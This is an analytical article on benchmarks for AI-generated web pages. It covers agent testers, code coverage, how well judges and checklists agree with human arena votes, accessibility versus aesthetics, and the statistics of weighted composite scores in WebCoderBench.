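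Average scores can make the agent look more accurate than its individual verdicts are, because false passes and false failures can cancel out. On tests of single functions, the agent's average was 0.770 and the engineers' was 0.775. On tests of how functions work together, the agent was more lenient, averaging 0.770 against the engineers' 0.720.

Another way to limit the agent's errors is to choose pages that it can handle. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) presents WebIGBench, which includes a page only if a reference agent first completed every planned action on it. This left 103 pages with 871 actions. If the agent later fails on a model's version of one of these pages, the fault is more likely to be in that version. However, the benchmark leaves out pages that agents can't operate, perhaps including some that people would find easy.

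### Exploring first and scoring afterwards

An agent with a checklist tests only what is on the list, and when an item fails, it is unclear whether the page or the agent was at fault. In *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), one agent explores the page without seeing the checklist, and a second agent judges the record afterwards. The 369 requests come from users of an internal copy of Code Arena at the Chinese company Tencent, and half are no longer than 105 characters. Language models drafted 5,088 criteria for these requests and people checked them; 2,706 concern functions and the rest concern content and appearance. Seventeen models each built an application for every request, 6,273 in all.

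First, a tool instruments the applications by adding a counter to every JavaScript statement. The benchmark uses these counters to calculate code coverage, the share of a program's statements that ran during a test. Instrumentation failed on only 7 of the applications, which the agent explored without coverage data.

Claude Opus 4.8 next explores the page as a software tester, for up to 100 steps. It reads a simplified version of the DOM but not the source code. When three interactions in a row add no coverage, a second language model reads the code that hasn't run and suggests what to try. Suppose 300 of the planner's 400 statements have run, which is 75% coverage, and the rest include a function that combines ingredients when a recipe appears twice. The second model could suggest putting lentil soup on both Tuesday and Thursday and opening the shopping list.

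A hundred steps produce far more material than a model can usefully read at once, so software condenses the record into a graph of page states, connected by arrows that represent the agent's actions. The software removes scripts, styles, changeable attributes and clock times from each saved copy of the page, then merges copies that have become identical. In the planner's graph, one state would be the empty week, another the open recipe form, and a third the week with lentil soup on Tuesday.

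Finally, a judging agent searches the record and decides whether the page meets each criterion on the checklist. It must cite runtime evidence, such as a step in the exploration or a screenshot. Code that never ran doesn't count, which should prevent many of the false passes that come from reading code. Other judges score appearance and usability.

This method can still fail features that work. The explorer doesn't know that the user asked for a shopping list, so it may never open one. The judge then has no evidence that the list works and has to fail it. Liu, Zou and colleagues accept this risk because a checklist would limit the exploration to what its writers thought of.

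The results suggest that false failures are rare on the best models' pages. Claude Opus 4.8's applications met 97.6% of the functional criteria on average, so false failures could have lowered its score by at most 2.4 percentage points. For MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest score at 87.2%, the limit is 12.8 points. High scores don't show how common false passes are. The benchmark's overall scores agreed with human preferences on 85.3% of 197 pairs of applications, but this doesn't show how often a verdict on a single criterion is right.

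With functional scores this high, small differences between models are hard to interpret. When the researchers replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the average functional score rose from 93.7% to 96.6%, about the same as the gap between the first and eighth models under the original judge. The ranking was much more stable, with 130 of 136 pairs of models keeping their order. Both judges used the same exploration records, so comparing their scores couldn't reveal mistakes by the explorer. Outsiders can't check for such mistakes either, because Tencent has released neither the requests nor the code.

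Other recent benchmarks collect their evidence differently. According to Liu, Zou and colleagues, WebCompass (1,526 tasks) guides the agent with a checklist. WebRISE (442 tasks) gives the agent a contract to verify and combines fixed rules with a language model's verdicts. In *Cookie-Bench* (2026), the agent plans its own interactions from the user's request and scoring comes afterwards, as in *WebCraftBench*, but *Cookie-Bench* doesn't measure how much of the page the agent has tried.

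The basic test in *I-WebGenBench* (2026), which has 201 tasks based on scientific papers, uses software to apply standard actions to each component it finds and record whether the DOM changes. It needs neither fixed names nor an agent's judgement. The test would catch the green planner's "Shopping list" button, which does nothing, but would pass a button that lists the wrong quantity of lentils, because the page still changes. Even so, it was informative, since models reliably produced pages that compiled and looked complete but had much more trouble making them respond.

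### What code coverage adds

Liu, Zou and colleagues tested whether coverage guidance helps on 360 applications built by Claude Opus 5. They measured function coverage, the share of functions that ran at least once. This is looser than statement coverage, because a function counts as covered even if some of its statements never ran.

| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Median function coverage | 91.9% | 94.3% |
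| Applications with full coverage | 38 | 52 |
| Applications below 90% | 139 | 99 |
| Applications below 70% | 17 | 15 |

The agent already reached most of the code on its own, so guidance could add little. It helped most on applications that the agent had explored fairly well but not completely. The researchers expect larger gains as models build more complex applications, which is plausible but untested. They also don't report whether the extra coverage changed any verdicts, which matters more to a benchmark than the coverage itself.

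Guidance hardly helped with the applications that had the lowest coverage, because most of them had faults that blocked further exploration and would also block a user, such as an error on the opening page. Very low coverage can therefore mean a broken page as well as a poor tester, and a person should look at the page before deciding which.

High coverage doesn't mean that a page is complete or correct. If a model never wrote code for a shopping list, the planner can reach 100% coverage without one. A function that doubles the servings but not the lentils counts as covered once it has run. The suggestions also draw on source code that users never see. If the planner has no visible way to delete a recipe, they might lead the agent to a keyboard shortcut that does it. The judge could then pass a feature that most users would never find.

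## Do pages that pass the checks win the comparisons?

The green planner's "Shopping list" button does nothing, so the white planner should win more votes, at least among people who press the button. No published study seems to have run individual checks, such as those for contrast, phone layout or errors, on pairs of pages from an arena and compared the results with the votes. Less direct evidence comes from attempts to predict people's choices with judge models, checklists and browser agents, and from older experiments on how people perceive websites.

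### How often do two people agree?

A check can hardly predict votes well if people often disagree. Li and colleagues measured this disagreement for *WebDevJudge* on 100 pairs of pages from WebDev Arena. Two annotators tried both pages in each pair and chose a winner or a tie. They agreed with each other on 65% of the pairs, and their choices matched the original voter's in 53%. Ties caused most of the disagreement. With ties left out, the annotators agreed with each other in 91.3% of cases and with the voter in 77.4%.

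The researchers then introduced a rubric for each request, a branching checklist of pass-or-fail items. On 50 pairs with handwritten rubrics, the annotators agreed 92% of the time. Excluding ties, they agreed 95.5% of the time, only about 4 points more than without a rubric. The rubrics therefore mostly helped the annotators agree on whether one page was better than the other, since they already agreed fairly well on which one was better.

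Writing a rubric by hand took about 20 minutes, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest. Its rubrics averaged 30 items, with about 16 on visible elements, 11 on interactions and 4 on the page's purpose. Agreement with these rubrics was almost as high, at 90%.

### Less noise, or a different question?

Li and colleagues see the higher agreement as a sign of better labels. A single arena vote may come from someone who was careless or in a hurry, and a rubric makes people look at the same things. But the rubric may also have replaced the annotators' preferences with the criteria it lists. High agreement doesn't rule this out. If annotators were told to choose the page with more words, they would agree almost every time, but their choices wouldn't show which page people want to use.

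Several details suggest that the question did change. Annotators had instructions to put working functions before looks unless the request focused on design, and to follow the rubric when a decision was hard. The instructions also discouraged ties, which could have raised agreement even without a rubric. The annotators were two of the paper's authors, both with a background in software engineering.

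The choice of requests also favoured function. A language model scored how much interaction each request called for, and the researchers dropped those that scored below 8 out of 10. Their example of a request that scores 3 asks for a "unique and incredibly beautiful design". The annotators therefore never saw many of the requests where taste matters most.

Li and colleagues don't report how often the rubric-based labels match the original votes, a figure that would help a great deal. The match should rise above 53% if the rubric removes noise, but it could stay the same or fall if the rubric changes the question.

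It would also help to have many people judge the same pairs, because stable differences between people reflect taste rather than noise. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), twenty people each judged the same 600 pairs of AI-built phone screens on a four-point scale that didn't allow ties.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The *WebDevJudge* labels seem to be a good measure of which page does more of what the user asked for, but a doubtful one of which page the user liked better.

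### Judges and checklists against people

The final data set has 654 pairs, of which 109 are ties. The table shows how often different evaluators matched the labels.

| Evaluator | All 654 pairs | The 545 pairs with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| People comparing the two pages | 84.6% | – |
| GPT-4.1 comparing the two pages | 70.3% | 83.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring each page separately | 63.9% | 72.1% |
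| UI-TARS-1.5 working through the rubric | 60.6% | 70.8% |
| Always choosing the side that won more often | 42.2% | 50.6% |

GPT-4.1 was the best judge model, though all of these models date from 2025. Detailed criteria made little difference when a judge compared two pages directly. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.0% without criteria and 70.2% with them, and GPT-4.1 scored 68.7% without them. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026), which also draws on WebDev Arena votes, reports a much larger effect, with 69.5% agreement for a judge that scores several dimensions and 48.5% for one that scores a single dimension. No judge in either study scored much above 70%.

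The closest evidence on whether pages that pass the checks win is the result for UI-TARS-1.5, a browser agent. The agent tried the rubric items on each page, and the page with the higher weighted pass rate counted as its choice. It picked the winner in about 71% of decided pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

This figure could be too high, because the annotators used the same rubrics to make the labels. It could also be too low, because the agent wrongly failed many working features on the separate set of small tasks. A more reliable tester might find a stronger link between passing and winning.

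When the agent used only the checklist items about a page's purpose, about four per page, it matched 39.5% of the labels, which is worse than always choosing the same side. With so few items, many pairs probably got equal scores and counted as ties.

### Letting the judge watch the page in use

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger and newer set of votes. The data are 6,858 pairs of pages from Code Arena in July 2026, with the users' votes unchanged. Several of the researchers work at Arena. A browser agent took up to 30 steps on each page. The judge model then received the code, a screenshot and a recording of the agent's actions, and predicted which page the user had chosen.

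With the code alone, Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of the votes. Adding the screenshot raised this to 67.6%, and adding the recording raised it to 69.1%. GPT 5.6 Luna gained nothing overall from either. Chi and colleagues suspect that it relies heavily on code and makes poor use of images. A reward model trained on 20,160 earlier votes did slightly better than both, at 70.8%. (The researchers also used such a reward model to train a page-building model.)

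A gain of 3.5 points is more meaningful than it may sound, because people can't predict a stranger's vote perfectly either. Li and colleagues' annotators matched the original voter in 77.4% of cases without ties. If that figure also holds for the newer pages, these judges' accuracy is already 70 to 75% of the way from chance (50%) to that of a second person.

The recordings may help mostly by showing how a page looks once it is running. In a side experiment on games, Chi and colleagues trained reward models without the code and varied how many frames of the recording the models received. Accuracy was 64.4% with the first frame, 67.8% with four frames and 69.3% with all 26. Four frames cover less than a second of recorded play, which is long enough to show whether a game starts and moves but far too short to show whether the second level works.

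Recordings helped more with the factual question of whether a given version of a game met a requirement. The researchers collected 412 requirements, largely from users' complaints, and GPT 5.6 Sol judged each one. For example, if a user wrote that the player fell through platforms, the requirement was that the player can stand on them.

| Requirements | Code only | Code and use of the game |
|---|---|---|
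| 323 broken | 63.0% correct | 71.1% correct |
| 89 working | 91.0% correct | 92.1% correct |
| Average of the two rows | 77.0% | 81.6% |

The published accuracy is the plain average in the last row. Because most of the requirements were broken, the model judged a lower share of all 412 correctly, about 69% when it had only the code and 76% when it used the game. Even when it used the game, it missed nearly three in ten broken features.

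GPT 5.6 Luna also got better at verifying requirements when it could use the game, although the recordings didn't help it predict votes overall. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but we would expect this difference if voters often choose for reasons other than whether everything works.

### What the filters removed

Chi and colleagues kept only pairs in which both pages built successfully and the user chose a winner. These filters make sense for training a judge, but they remove the data needed to measure how many votes pages lose by failing to build.

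Filtering out pairs in which a page failed to build can make a useful check look worthless. Suppose an arena has 1,000 decided votes. In 200 of them, one page failed to build, and that page lost 190 times. In the other 800, both pages built. Someone who always picks the page that built, and tosses a coin when both did, would match about 590 of the 1,000 votes. After the filter, the same person would match only about half of the remaining 800, even though the build check correctly predicted 95% of the votes where it applied.

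*WebDevJudge* has the same gap. Of 2,460 pairs that had passed the earlier filters, Li and colleagues discarded 747, or 30%, because a page failed to deploy or came up blank in their set-up. Some of these pages failed only because they needed an uncommon library, and may have worked for the original voter. Since plain failures led to many of WebDev Arena's "both bad" votes, the discarded pairs probably include many where an automatic check would have matched the vote.

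Another filter probably has the opposite effect, making function look more important than it is in the full arena. Chi and colleagues dropped votes from users who had spent less than a minute on the pages, and the median user in the remaining data spent about three minutes. People who vote after ten seconds have seen little more than the design.

### High agreement without an accessibility check

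Agreement with people was higher for *WebCraftBench*, in which one agent explores a page and others judge the record. Liu, Zou and colleagues compared its scores with human choices on 197 pairs from Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena. People preferred the higher-scoring page in 168 pairs, or 85.3%. With so few pairs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 80% to 90%. Agreement was 73.8% in the 65 pairs with nearly equal scores and 90.9% in the other 132.

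Six annotators had first reviewed every vote, however, and corrected those they considered irresponsible. The paper doesn't report how many they changed. On pairs with a winner, GPT-4.1 matched 83.5% of the rubric-based labels in *WebDevJudge*, while the best predictor in Chi and colleagues' data matched 70.8% of raw votes. The pages and models also differ, but much of the gap may come from the reviewing, because careful reviewers are easier to predict than ordinary users.

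*WebCraftBench* also ranks models much as Code Arena does. For the 17 models on both lists, the rank correlation was 0.890 (1 would mean identical order), which corresponds to a typical difference of about two places. Rankings are easier to match than individual choices because averaging over hundreds of requests removes much of the chance in single votes. The models also ranged from Claude Opus 5 to much weaker ones, and almost any sensible test would put them in roughly the right order.

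*WebCraftBench* reaches a correlation of 0.890 with Code Arena without any rule-based checks. Judge models give all the scores, and they judge appearance from up to five screenshots. None of the 14 aspects of appearance and usability specifically covers screen readers, keyboard use, narrow screens or loading time. The correlation could still be 0.890 if all 17 models had left every field in their recipe forms unlabelled, and a model that labelled every field would get no credit for doing so.

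High agreement with votes is therefore good evidence that a benchmark measures what voters notice, and no evidence that it measures anything else.

### Do attractive pages seem to work better?

Voters may also misjudge what they do notice. *What Is Beautiful Is Usable* (Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar, 2000) had people rate the beauty and usability of a simulated cash machine before and after using it. The versions differed in how they looked and how well they worked. People who found the machine beautiful also tended to find it usable, both before and after using it. Its looks affected how usable people thought it was afterwards, but how well it actually worked did not.

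Later studies have not always found this. In *Is Beautiful Really Usable?*, Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012) gave 80 people one of four versions of an online shop. The shop's looks didn't change how usable people found it, but people who had struggled with a badly organised version rated it as less attractive afterwards. The faults in that shop got in the way of nearly everything people tried to do. Attractive looks may hide a small fault better than a large one, and a voter who keeps pressing a "Shopping list" button that doesn't work may start to find the page's photographs less attractive.

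The scores from *WebCraftBench* show when it is risky to judge a page's function by its looks. Across the 17 models, average scores for appearance and usability had a correlation of 0.85, so models that built prettier pages generally built more usable ones. Across individual pages, the correlation was only 0.36. A voter who assumes that the prettier page works better will usually be right about which model is stronger but often wrong about the two pages on the screen. (A judge model gave both scores, so people's ratings might be related differently.)

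Among the 50 pairs in *WebCraftBench* with the largest score differences, people preferred the lower-scoring page only once. The voter chose a polished game, which crashed soon after the player entered it, over a plainer page with a working Sudoku. The choice stood after the six annotators reviewed it. Liu, Zou and colleagues point out that the vote alone doesn't show how the voter weighed looks against function. The voter may have seen the crash and not minded, or may never have started the game.

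### Can an accessible page be attractive?

If accessible pages were uglier, pages that passed accessibility checks would tend to lose votes, and a model could climb an arena's ranking by ignoring WCAG. In *Tension, what tension?*, Petrie, Hamilton and King (2004) argued that accessible sites need not be plain, although many designers used to believe they had to be. Some accessible sites do have rich visual design, but a few examples can't show how accessibility and visual appeal are related on average. The study ran automated tests on 1,000 home pages and then tested 100 sites with users. About 45% of the problems in the user tests didn't fall under any checkpoint of the guidelines at the time, so a check of those rules alone would have missed them.

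*The Interplay Between Web Aesthetics and Accessibility* (Mbipom and Harper, 2011) examined whether a page's looks are related to its accessibility. Thirty sighted people looked at each of 50 home pages for four seconds and rated how clean, pleasing, fascinating, creative and beautiful it was. Eleven experts then checked 16 of the pages by hand for barriers to people who are blind, have low vision or are colour-blind. Pages that looked clean tended to have fewer barriers. Mbipom and Harper found no such relationship for the other four ratings, and concluded that an attractive or expressive design is not an obstacle to accessibility.

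This conclusion rests on only 16 pages. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one in either direction. The result does make a strong conflict less likely.

For AI-built pages, whether accessibility conflicts with voters' preferences probably depends on the rule. Adding a label that only a screen reader announces doesn't change how the page looks, so it can't lose votes. Darkening the text does change the design, and some voters may prefer the pale grey that Huq and colleagues found across their 90 sites.

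### Checks that predict votes, and checks that don't

The next table sorts some checks by what a voter with good eyesight, a mouse and a large monitor would notice. It is based on how the checks work, since nobody has measured how they relate to votes.

| Check | What this voter notices when a page fails | Who could confirm that the check matters |
|---|---|---|
| The page builds and opens | An error or an empty screen | Voters |
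| The shopping list works | A dead button, if the voter presses it | Voters who try the main functions |
| Recipes survive a reload | Nothing, unless the voter reloads | People who use the planner for a week |
| The page fits a narrow screen | Nothing | People with phones |
| Form fields have labels for screen readers | Nothing | Blind users |

Checks that a page builds and that its main functions work should predict votes. If they don't, the checks may be faulty, or voters may not be trying the functions. The main advantage of these checks is that they save voters' time.

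The checks for narrow screens and screen readers are useful because they don't depend on votes. If a label check predicted votes perfectly, a benchmark could do without it, because the votes would already contain its information. But a check isn't valuable just because it fails to predict votes. The number of console errors per thousand lines of code might also be unrelated to votes, because it measures nothing that matters to anyone. A check that doesn't predict votes needs other evidence of its value, such as tests with the people it is supposed to protect.

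When a benchmark ranks models differently from an arena, its makers can easily forget that the benchmark may be the one at fault. *ArtifactsBench* (2025) placed the model o3-mini slightly higher than human voters did. The paper attributes this to o3-mini's code being robust, fast and easy to extend, strengths that "human preference may underweight". This may be true, since arena users never have to maintain the code. But the benchmark could equally have given these qualities too much weight, and the difference in rank fits both explanations.

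An automatic check can also measure a property well without showing whether that property wins votes. In *LongWebBench* (2026), automatic scores for page length had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings, compared with 0.60 for visual style. This shows that a machine can judge length more reliably than style, but not that people prefer longer pages. *UI-Bench* (2025) uses automatic scores for beauty only as supporting information, even though one such scorer reached a correlation of about 0.85 with people's ratings on the scorer's own data. The benchmark relies instead on experts who compare pages without knowing which tool made them.

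The data for a direct test now exist. Chi and colleagues have released 6,390 of their pairs, each with both websites and the vote. Zhuo and colleagues also logged execution results alongside the votes in *BigCodeArena*. Anyone could run axe-core or an overflow test on both pages of every pair and count how often the page with the better result won. If the pages differed on a check in 2,000 pairs and the check were unrelated to the votes, the page with the better result would win between about 48% and 52% of the time, so even a 53% win rate would stand out.

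Even if pages that pass a check win more often, that wouldn't show that voters care about the property it measures. Stronger models may write better labels and also design prettier pages, so pages with labels could win even if no voter noticed the labels. To test whether a property itself affects votes, researchers could take one page, such as a recipe planner, darken its grey text, change nothing else, and have people vote between the two versions.

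## What happens when the checks are averaged into one score?

A recipe planner can have readable text, a working shopping list and a layout that breaks on phones. To rank models by a single number, a benchmark maker has to decide how much each of these matters, usually by multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. A check's influence on the ranking also depends on how much the models differ on it, so even carefully chosen weights can mislead.

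*WebCoderBench*, the benchmark with the overflow and console-error scores described earlier, is a good case to study because Liu and colleagues published enough numbers for outsiders to break down its total score.

### From 24 metrics to one number

Liu and colleagues released the benchmark in January 2026 and presented it in July at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Its 1,572 requests come from a week of real traffic on a company's AI service. Twelve language models each built one page per request, and two agents built pages for 165 of the requests. Each page can receive 24 scores from 0 to 100. Software calculates 19 of them, and judge models give the other five. The scores fall into nine groups, which the paper calls perspectives.

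The weights come from an internal survey at the company. The researchers received 899 responses and kept the 141 that had taken more than two minutes. Each respondent ranked the nine perspectives by importance, then the metrics within each.

A Borda count, which gives points for each position in a ranking, turned the answers into weights. The published figures fit a scheme in which first place among the nine perspectives earns 8 points, second place 7, and last place none. A perspective's weight is its share of all the points. If three people rank functional alignment first, second and fourth, it gets 8 + 7 + 5 = 20 of the 108 points they award, or 18.5%. The same method divides each perspective's weight among its metrics.

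The 24 metrics have different averages and spreads, so the next step standardises them:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is a page's score on a metric, μ is the average over all pages, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average. If a planner scores 80 on a metric with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 20, its z-score is 0.5. The benchmark then averages each model's z-scores for each metric, multiplies each average by the metric's weight and adds the results. The paper gives the total in per cent, so an average of 0.5 on a metric with a weight of 5% adds 2.5 points.

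| Perspective | What it covers | Weight | Weight from designers' answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional alignment | Functions the user asked for | 13.8% | 16.7% |
| Content alignment | Text, pictures and data the user asked for | 12.5% | 9.7% |
| Content quality | Wording, images, broken links | 12.1% | 6.9% |
| Code quality | Correctness, error handling, console errors | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| Performance | Lighthouse speed score | 11.5% | 5.6% |
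| Accessibility | Disability access, browsers, phones | 9.9% | 11.1% |
| Visual alignment | Colours and layout the user asked for | 9.7% | 18.1% |
| Maintainability | Unused code, comments | 9.6% | 5.6% |
| Visual quality | General looks, consistency, spacing | 9.0% | 20.8% |

### Do the weights reflect what people prefer?

Liu and colleagues call the weights "human-preference-aligned". Survey-based weights are better than ones researchers make up, but the survey recorded what people say matters, and nobody compared the answers with votes on actual pages. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a paper on the stated and actual preferences of language models, notes that economists have long found gaps between the two in people. Stated preferences tend to reflect ideals or what sounds respectable. Visual quality came last in this survey, yet looks seem to count for a lot when people vote in an arena.

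The respondents weren't typical users either. They included developers, testers, data scientists, product managers and lawyers, who were asked to imagine themselves as end users. The only two designers gave visual quality more than twice the weight that the whole group did. Two designers are too few to represent their profession, but this gap and the fact that 84% of the responses were too hasty to use suggest that the weights depend a good deal on who answered.

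The Borda count also discards how strongly people feel. A respondent who thinks a working shopping list matters a hundred times more than tidy code can only rank it higher. Even a perspective that everybody ranked first would get only 8 of every 36 points, or 22%. This brings the weights closer together and helps explain why doing what the user asked has less than 1.5 times the weight of maintainability.

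The questionnaire also defined accessibility broadly, as whether a page "benefits disabled people and displays correctly across different devices and browsers", so a respondent who ranked it highly may have been thinking of blind users or of their own phone. The published z-scores imply that disability access itself has a weight of only about 3%, compared with about 4% for the phone-overflow test and 2.5% for browser compatibility (own calculation). A reader who sees "accessibility, 9.9%" would probably expect disability access to have a much larger weight.

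### First overall, last on accessibility

The next table shows where three models got their points.

| Perspective | GPT-5 High | GLM-4.5 | GPT-5-Codex High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional, visual and content alignment together | 11.37 | 2.88 | 6.29 |
| Code quality | 2.15 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Visual quality | 1.36 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| Content quality | −1.17 | 5.03 | −1.14 |
| Performance | 1.27 | 0.46 | −2.14 |
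| Accessibility | −2.05 | 0.17 | 1.78 |
| Maintainability | 0.88 | 0.61 | −7.52 |
| Total | 13.81 | 11.76 | −0.03 |
| Rank of 14 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

GPT-5 High has the highest total and the lowest accessibility score of all 14 systems. This can happen because high scores on some measures offset low scores on others in a weighted sum. Its accessibility score lowers its total by about 2 points, and its alignment scores raise it by more than five times as much. Someone who chose the top model for a public-service website based only on the total would not see this weakness in accessibility.

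Some of that low accessibility score comes from the overflow test, which detects faults that have little to do with disability. But GPT-5 High also had the lowest average on Lighthouse's accessibility audits, so the warning would be justified.

Its lead also depends heavily on one judge, GPT-5-chat, a model from the same family that scored all three alignment perspectives. Liu and colleagues used different judge models for different metrics to limit favouritism, but that doesn't prevent favouritism within these three. On the other six perspectives alone, GPT-5 High would rank fourth and GLM-4.5 first (own calculation). However, GPT-5 High may simply be better at doing what users ask.

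The judge also read the code without using the page, which led to many false passes in *WebDevJudge*. Liu, Zou and colleagues criticize *WebCoderBench* for the same reason.

### Ninth because of missing comments

GPT-5-Codex High scores above average on six of the nine perspectives but ranks ninth overall. Without maintainability, it would score 7.49 and rank third, behind GPT-5 High (12.93) and GLM-4.5 (11.15) and ahead of MiniMax-M2 (5.62). We calculated these scores by subtracting each model's maintainability points from its published total.

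The two maintainability metrics measure unused code and the share of lines that are comments (notes to programmers that browsers ignore). GPT-5-Codex High was close to average on unused code, at −0.12, but it averaged −1.31 on comments, the lowest value of any system on any metric. The published figures imply a weight of about 5.3% for the comment metric, which therefore accounts for 7.0 of the 7.5 points the system lost. Removing that metric alone would put the system third.

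The formula for the comment score is

score = min(100, 60 + 10 × √(comment rate))

If the rate is in per cent, a page without comments scores 60, one with 4% comment lines scores 80, and one with 16% or more scores 100. Comments can help a programmer who later has to change the planner, but they don't help the person who uses it to plan dinner. The formula also counts comments whether or not they explain anything.

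The designers' weights would also lift GPT-5-Codex High to third, assuming the weights within each perspective are still divided the same way (own calculation). GPT-5 High and GLM-4.5 keep the first two places in both versions, so the top of this ranking is fairly robust to these changes. But the place of a model with one extreme score depends on what the benchmark's makers chose to include.

### Why the assigned weight isn't the real one

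Effective weight is how much a component actually moves the ranking. To see how it can differ from the assigned weight, suppose a benchmark gives half the weight to taste, as scored by a judge model, and half to automatic checks. Across models, the taste scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the check scores one of 10. If the two are uncorrelated, each contributes to the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) in proportion to

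(weight × standard deviation)²

For taste this is (0.5 × 2)² = 1, and for the checks it is (0.5 × 10)² = 25. Taste therefore accounts for 1/26, or about 4%, of the variance in the total, although its assigned weight is 50%.

Here is what that does to two models:

| | Taste | Checks | Plain average | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 70 | 66 | +0.25 |
| Model B | 58 | 80 | 69 | −0.25 |

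The averages across all models are 60 for taste and 75 for the checks. Model A is two standard deviations ahead on taste and only one behind on the checks. It loses on the plain average but wins when the scores are standardised.

Benchmark makers can easily give one measure too much influence by accident. Judge models often give most pages similar marks for appearance, while a pass-or-fail check produces zeros and hundreds, so the check tends to affect a plain average more. Plain averages are common. *LongWebBench*, for instance, averages four Lighthouse scores into a mark for code quality, and whichever score varies most between models will tend to have the most influence, regardless of its importance.

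The problem is old outside AI. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) examined six well-known indices of universities and countries. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only about 9% of the influence on the overall score. This ratio was the main measure of teaching, so the ranking rewarded teaching much less than its published weights suggested.

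### What standardising repairs, and what it leaves

Standardising gives every metric the same spread, so a metric no longer has more influence on the average just because its scores range widely. In the example with taste and checks, each would account for half of the variance. Standardising also removes the effect of units, which matters when one metric is measured in pixels and another in number of errors.

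Standardising the checks and weighting them equally doesn't remove the effect of correlation. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to standardised scores for publications, teaching and administration. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are unrelated to both, publications account for only 23% of the variance in the total, not a third. Teaching and administration tend to rise and fall together, so the total partly counts the same thing twice. A web benchmark with five overlapping accessibility checks and one measure of taste would have the same problem.

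When the parts of a score are correlated, psychologists define a part's effective weight as the covariance of the weighted part with the total, divided by the variance of the total. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The effective weights add up to 100%, though a single weight can be negative. The next table applies this definition to the 14 published totals in *WebCoderBench*. The last column leaves out GPT-4o because it scored so far below the others that it dominates the result when included.

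| Perspective | Assigned weight | Effective weight, all 14 systems | Effective weight without GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional alignment | 13.8% | 29% | 26% |
| Content alignment | 12.5% | 18% | 14% |
| Content quality | 12.1% | 7% | 13% |
| Code quality | 12.0% | 6% | 13% |
| Performance | 11.5% | 6% | 2% |
| Accessibility | 9.9% | −1% | −6% |
| Visual alignment | 9.7% | 16% | 10% |
| Maintainability | 9.6% | 14% | 15% |
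| Visual quality | 9.0% | 6% | 14% |

(Own calculation; the columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

The three alignment perspectives have 36% of the assigned weight but account for about 62% of the variance in the total score, or half if GPT-4o is excluded. One judge scored all three in the same way, and a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. The biggest influence on this benchmark's total is therefore a language model's assessment of the code, rather than the easy automatic checks.

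The negative figure for accessibility means that systems with high totals tended to have low accessibility scores, so other components outweighed this one. A model doesn't gain by being inaccessible, since every accessibility point still raises its total. With so few systems, the pattern may not hold for newer models, but it shows that a weight of 9.9% doesn't guarantee that accessibility will influence which system wins.

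Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, use the correlations between the components to adjust the weights until each component has its intended share of influence. However, some of the adjusted weights may be negative. Paruolo and colleagues found that four of the five indices they tried to correct in a similar way needed negative weights. In a web benchmark, a planner could then lose points for fixing its labels, which would be hard to justify to a developer. It seems better to merge overlapping checks before assigning weights.

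*WebCoderBench* also standardises scores across pages, whereas the ranking compares models. On a layout metric such as the alignment of columns, most of the variation is between pages, and the models' averages differ little. Comments depend more on the model's habits. The models' averages range from −0.26 to 0.14 for layout consistency and from −1.31 to 0.57 for comments. With equal weights, comments would therefore separate the models almost five times as widely as layout consistency. To give the two metrics equal influence on the ranking, *WebCoderBench* would have to standardise the models' averages instead, though with only 14 systems those spreads would be uncertain.

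Standardising also leaves noise in the scores. If every planner loads in about a second, the speed scores may differ mainly because the testing machine was busier at some moments than at others. Dividing by the small standard deviation then makes these accidental differences as large as the gap between a working and a broken shopping list.

How much a noisy metric distorts the ranking depends on the number of pages. If a metric were pure noise, a model's average over 1,572 pages would typically be only 0.025 standard deviations from zero, so the metric would take up weight in the score without adding information, but would hardly change the ranking. Over 20 pages the typical distance would be 0.22, as large as many of the real differences between models in *WebCoderBench*.

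Paruolo and colleagues also warn that standardising works less well for very lopsided scores. Suppose a check gives 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A failure has a z-score of −1 if half of all pages fail, but about −10 if only one page in a hundred does. The rarer failure therefore pulls the page's average down about ten times as much, even if it is as minor as a missing tab icon.

Finally, z-scores depend on which systems are in the comparison. Adding a very weak model raises the average z-scores of all the others, even if their pages haven't changed. It can also increase the spread of some metrics more than others, which changes how much each metric counts toward the total. Totals from two editions of a benchmark are therefore not comparable unless its makers keep the original averages and standard deviations. Like an arena score, a total is only relative, so a positive one doesn't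 mean a model's pages are good.

### Pages that get no score

A weighted sum also needs a rule for missing scores. For every metric, Liu and colleagues leave out the pages that can't be scored, because they think zeros would distort the z-scores and that the number of such pages is similar across models.

The concern about distortion is reasonable. If most pages score around 90 for speed with a standard deviation of 10, a zero is nine standard deviations below the average. A few dozen zeros would also increase the standard deviation, which would shrink the differences between the other pages' standardized scores.

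Whether leaving a page out is fair depends on why it has no score. Liu and colleagues found four reasons:

| Reason | Example | Is leaving the page out fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to score | A planner without pictures can't have blurred ones | Yes |
| An external tool fails | Lighthouse times out or the page doesn't render | Only if the tool is at fault |
| The code confuses the judge | A model repeats ">" for hundreds of thousands of tokens | No, the model produced the faulty code |
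| The page keeps loading or closes | It needs a data file that doesn't exist | Usually not |

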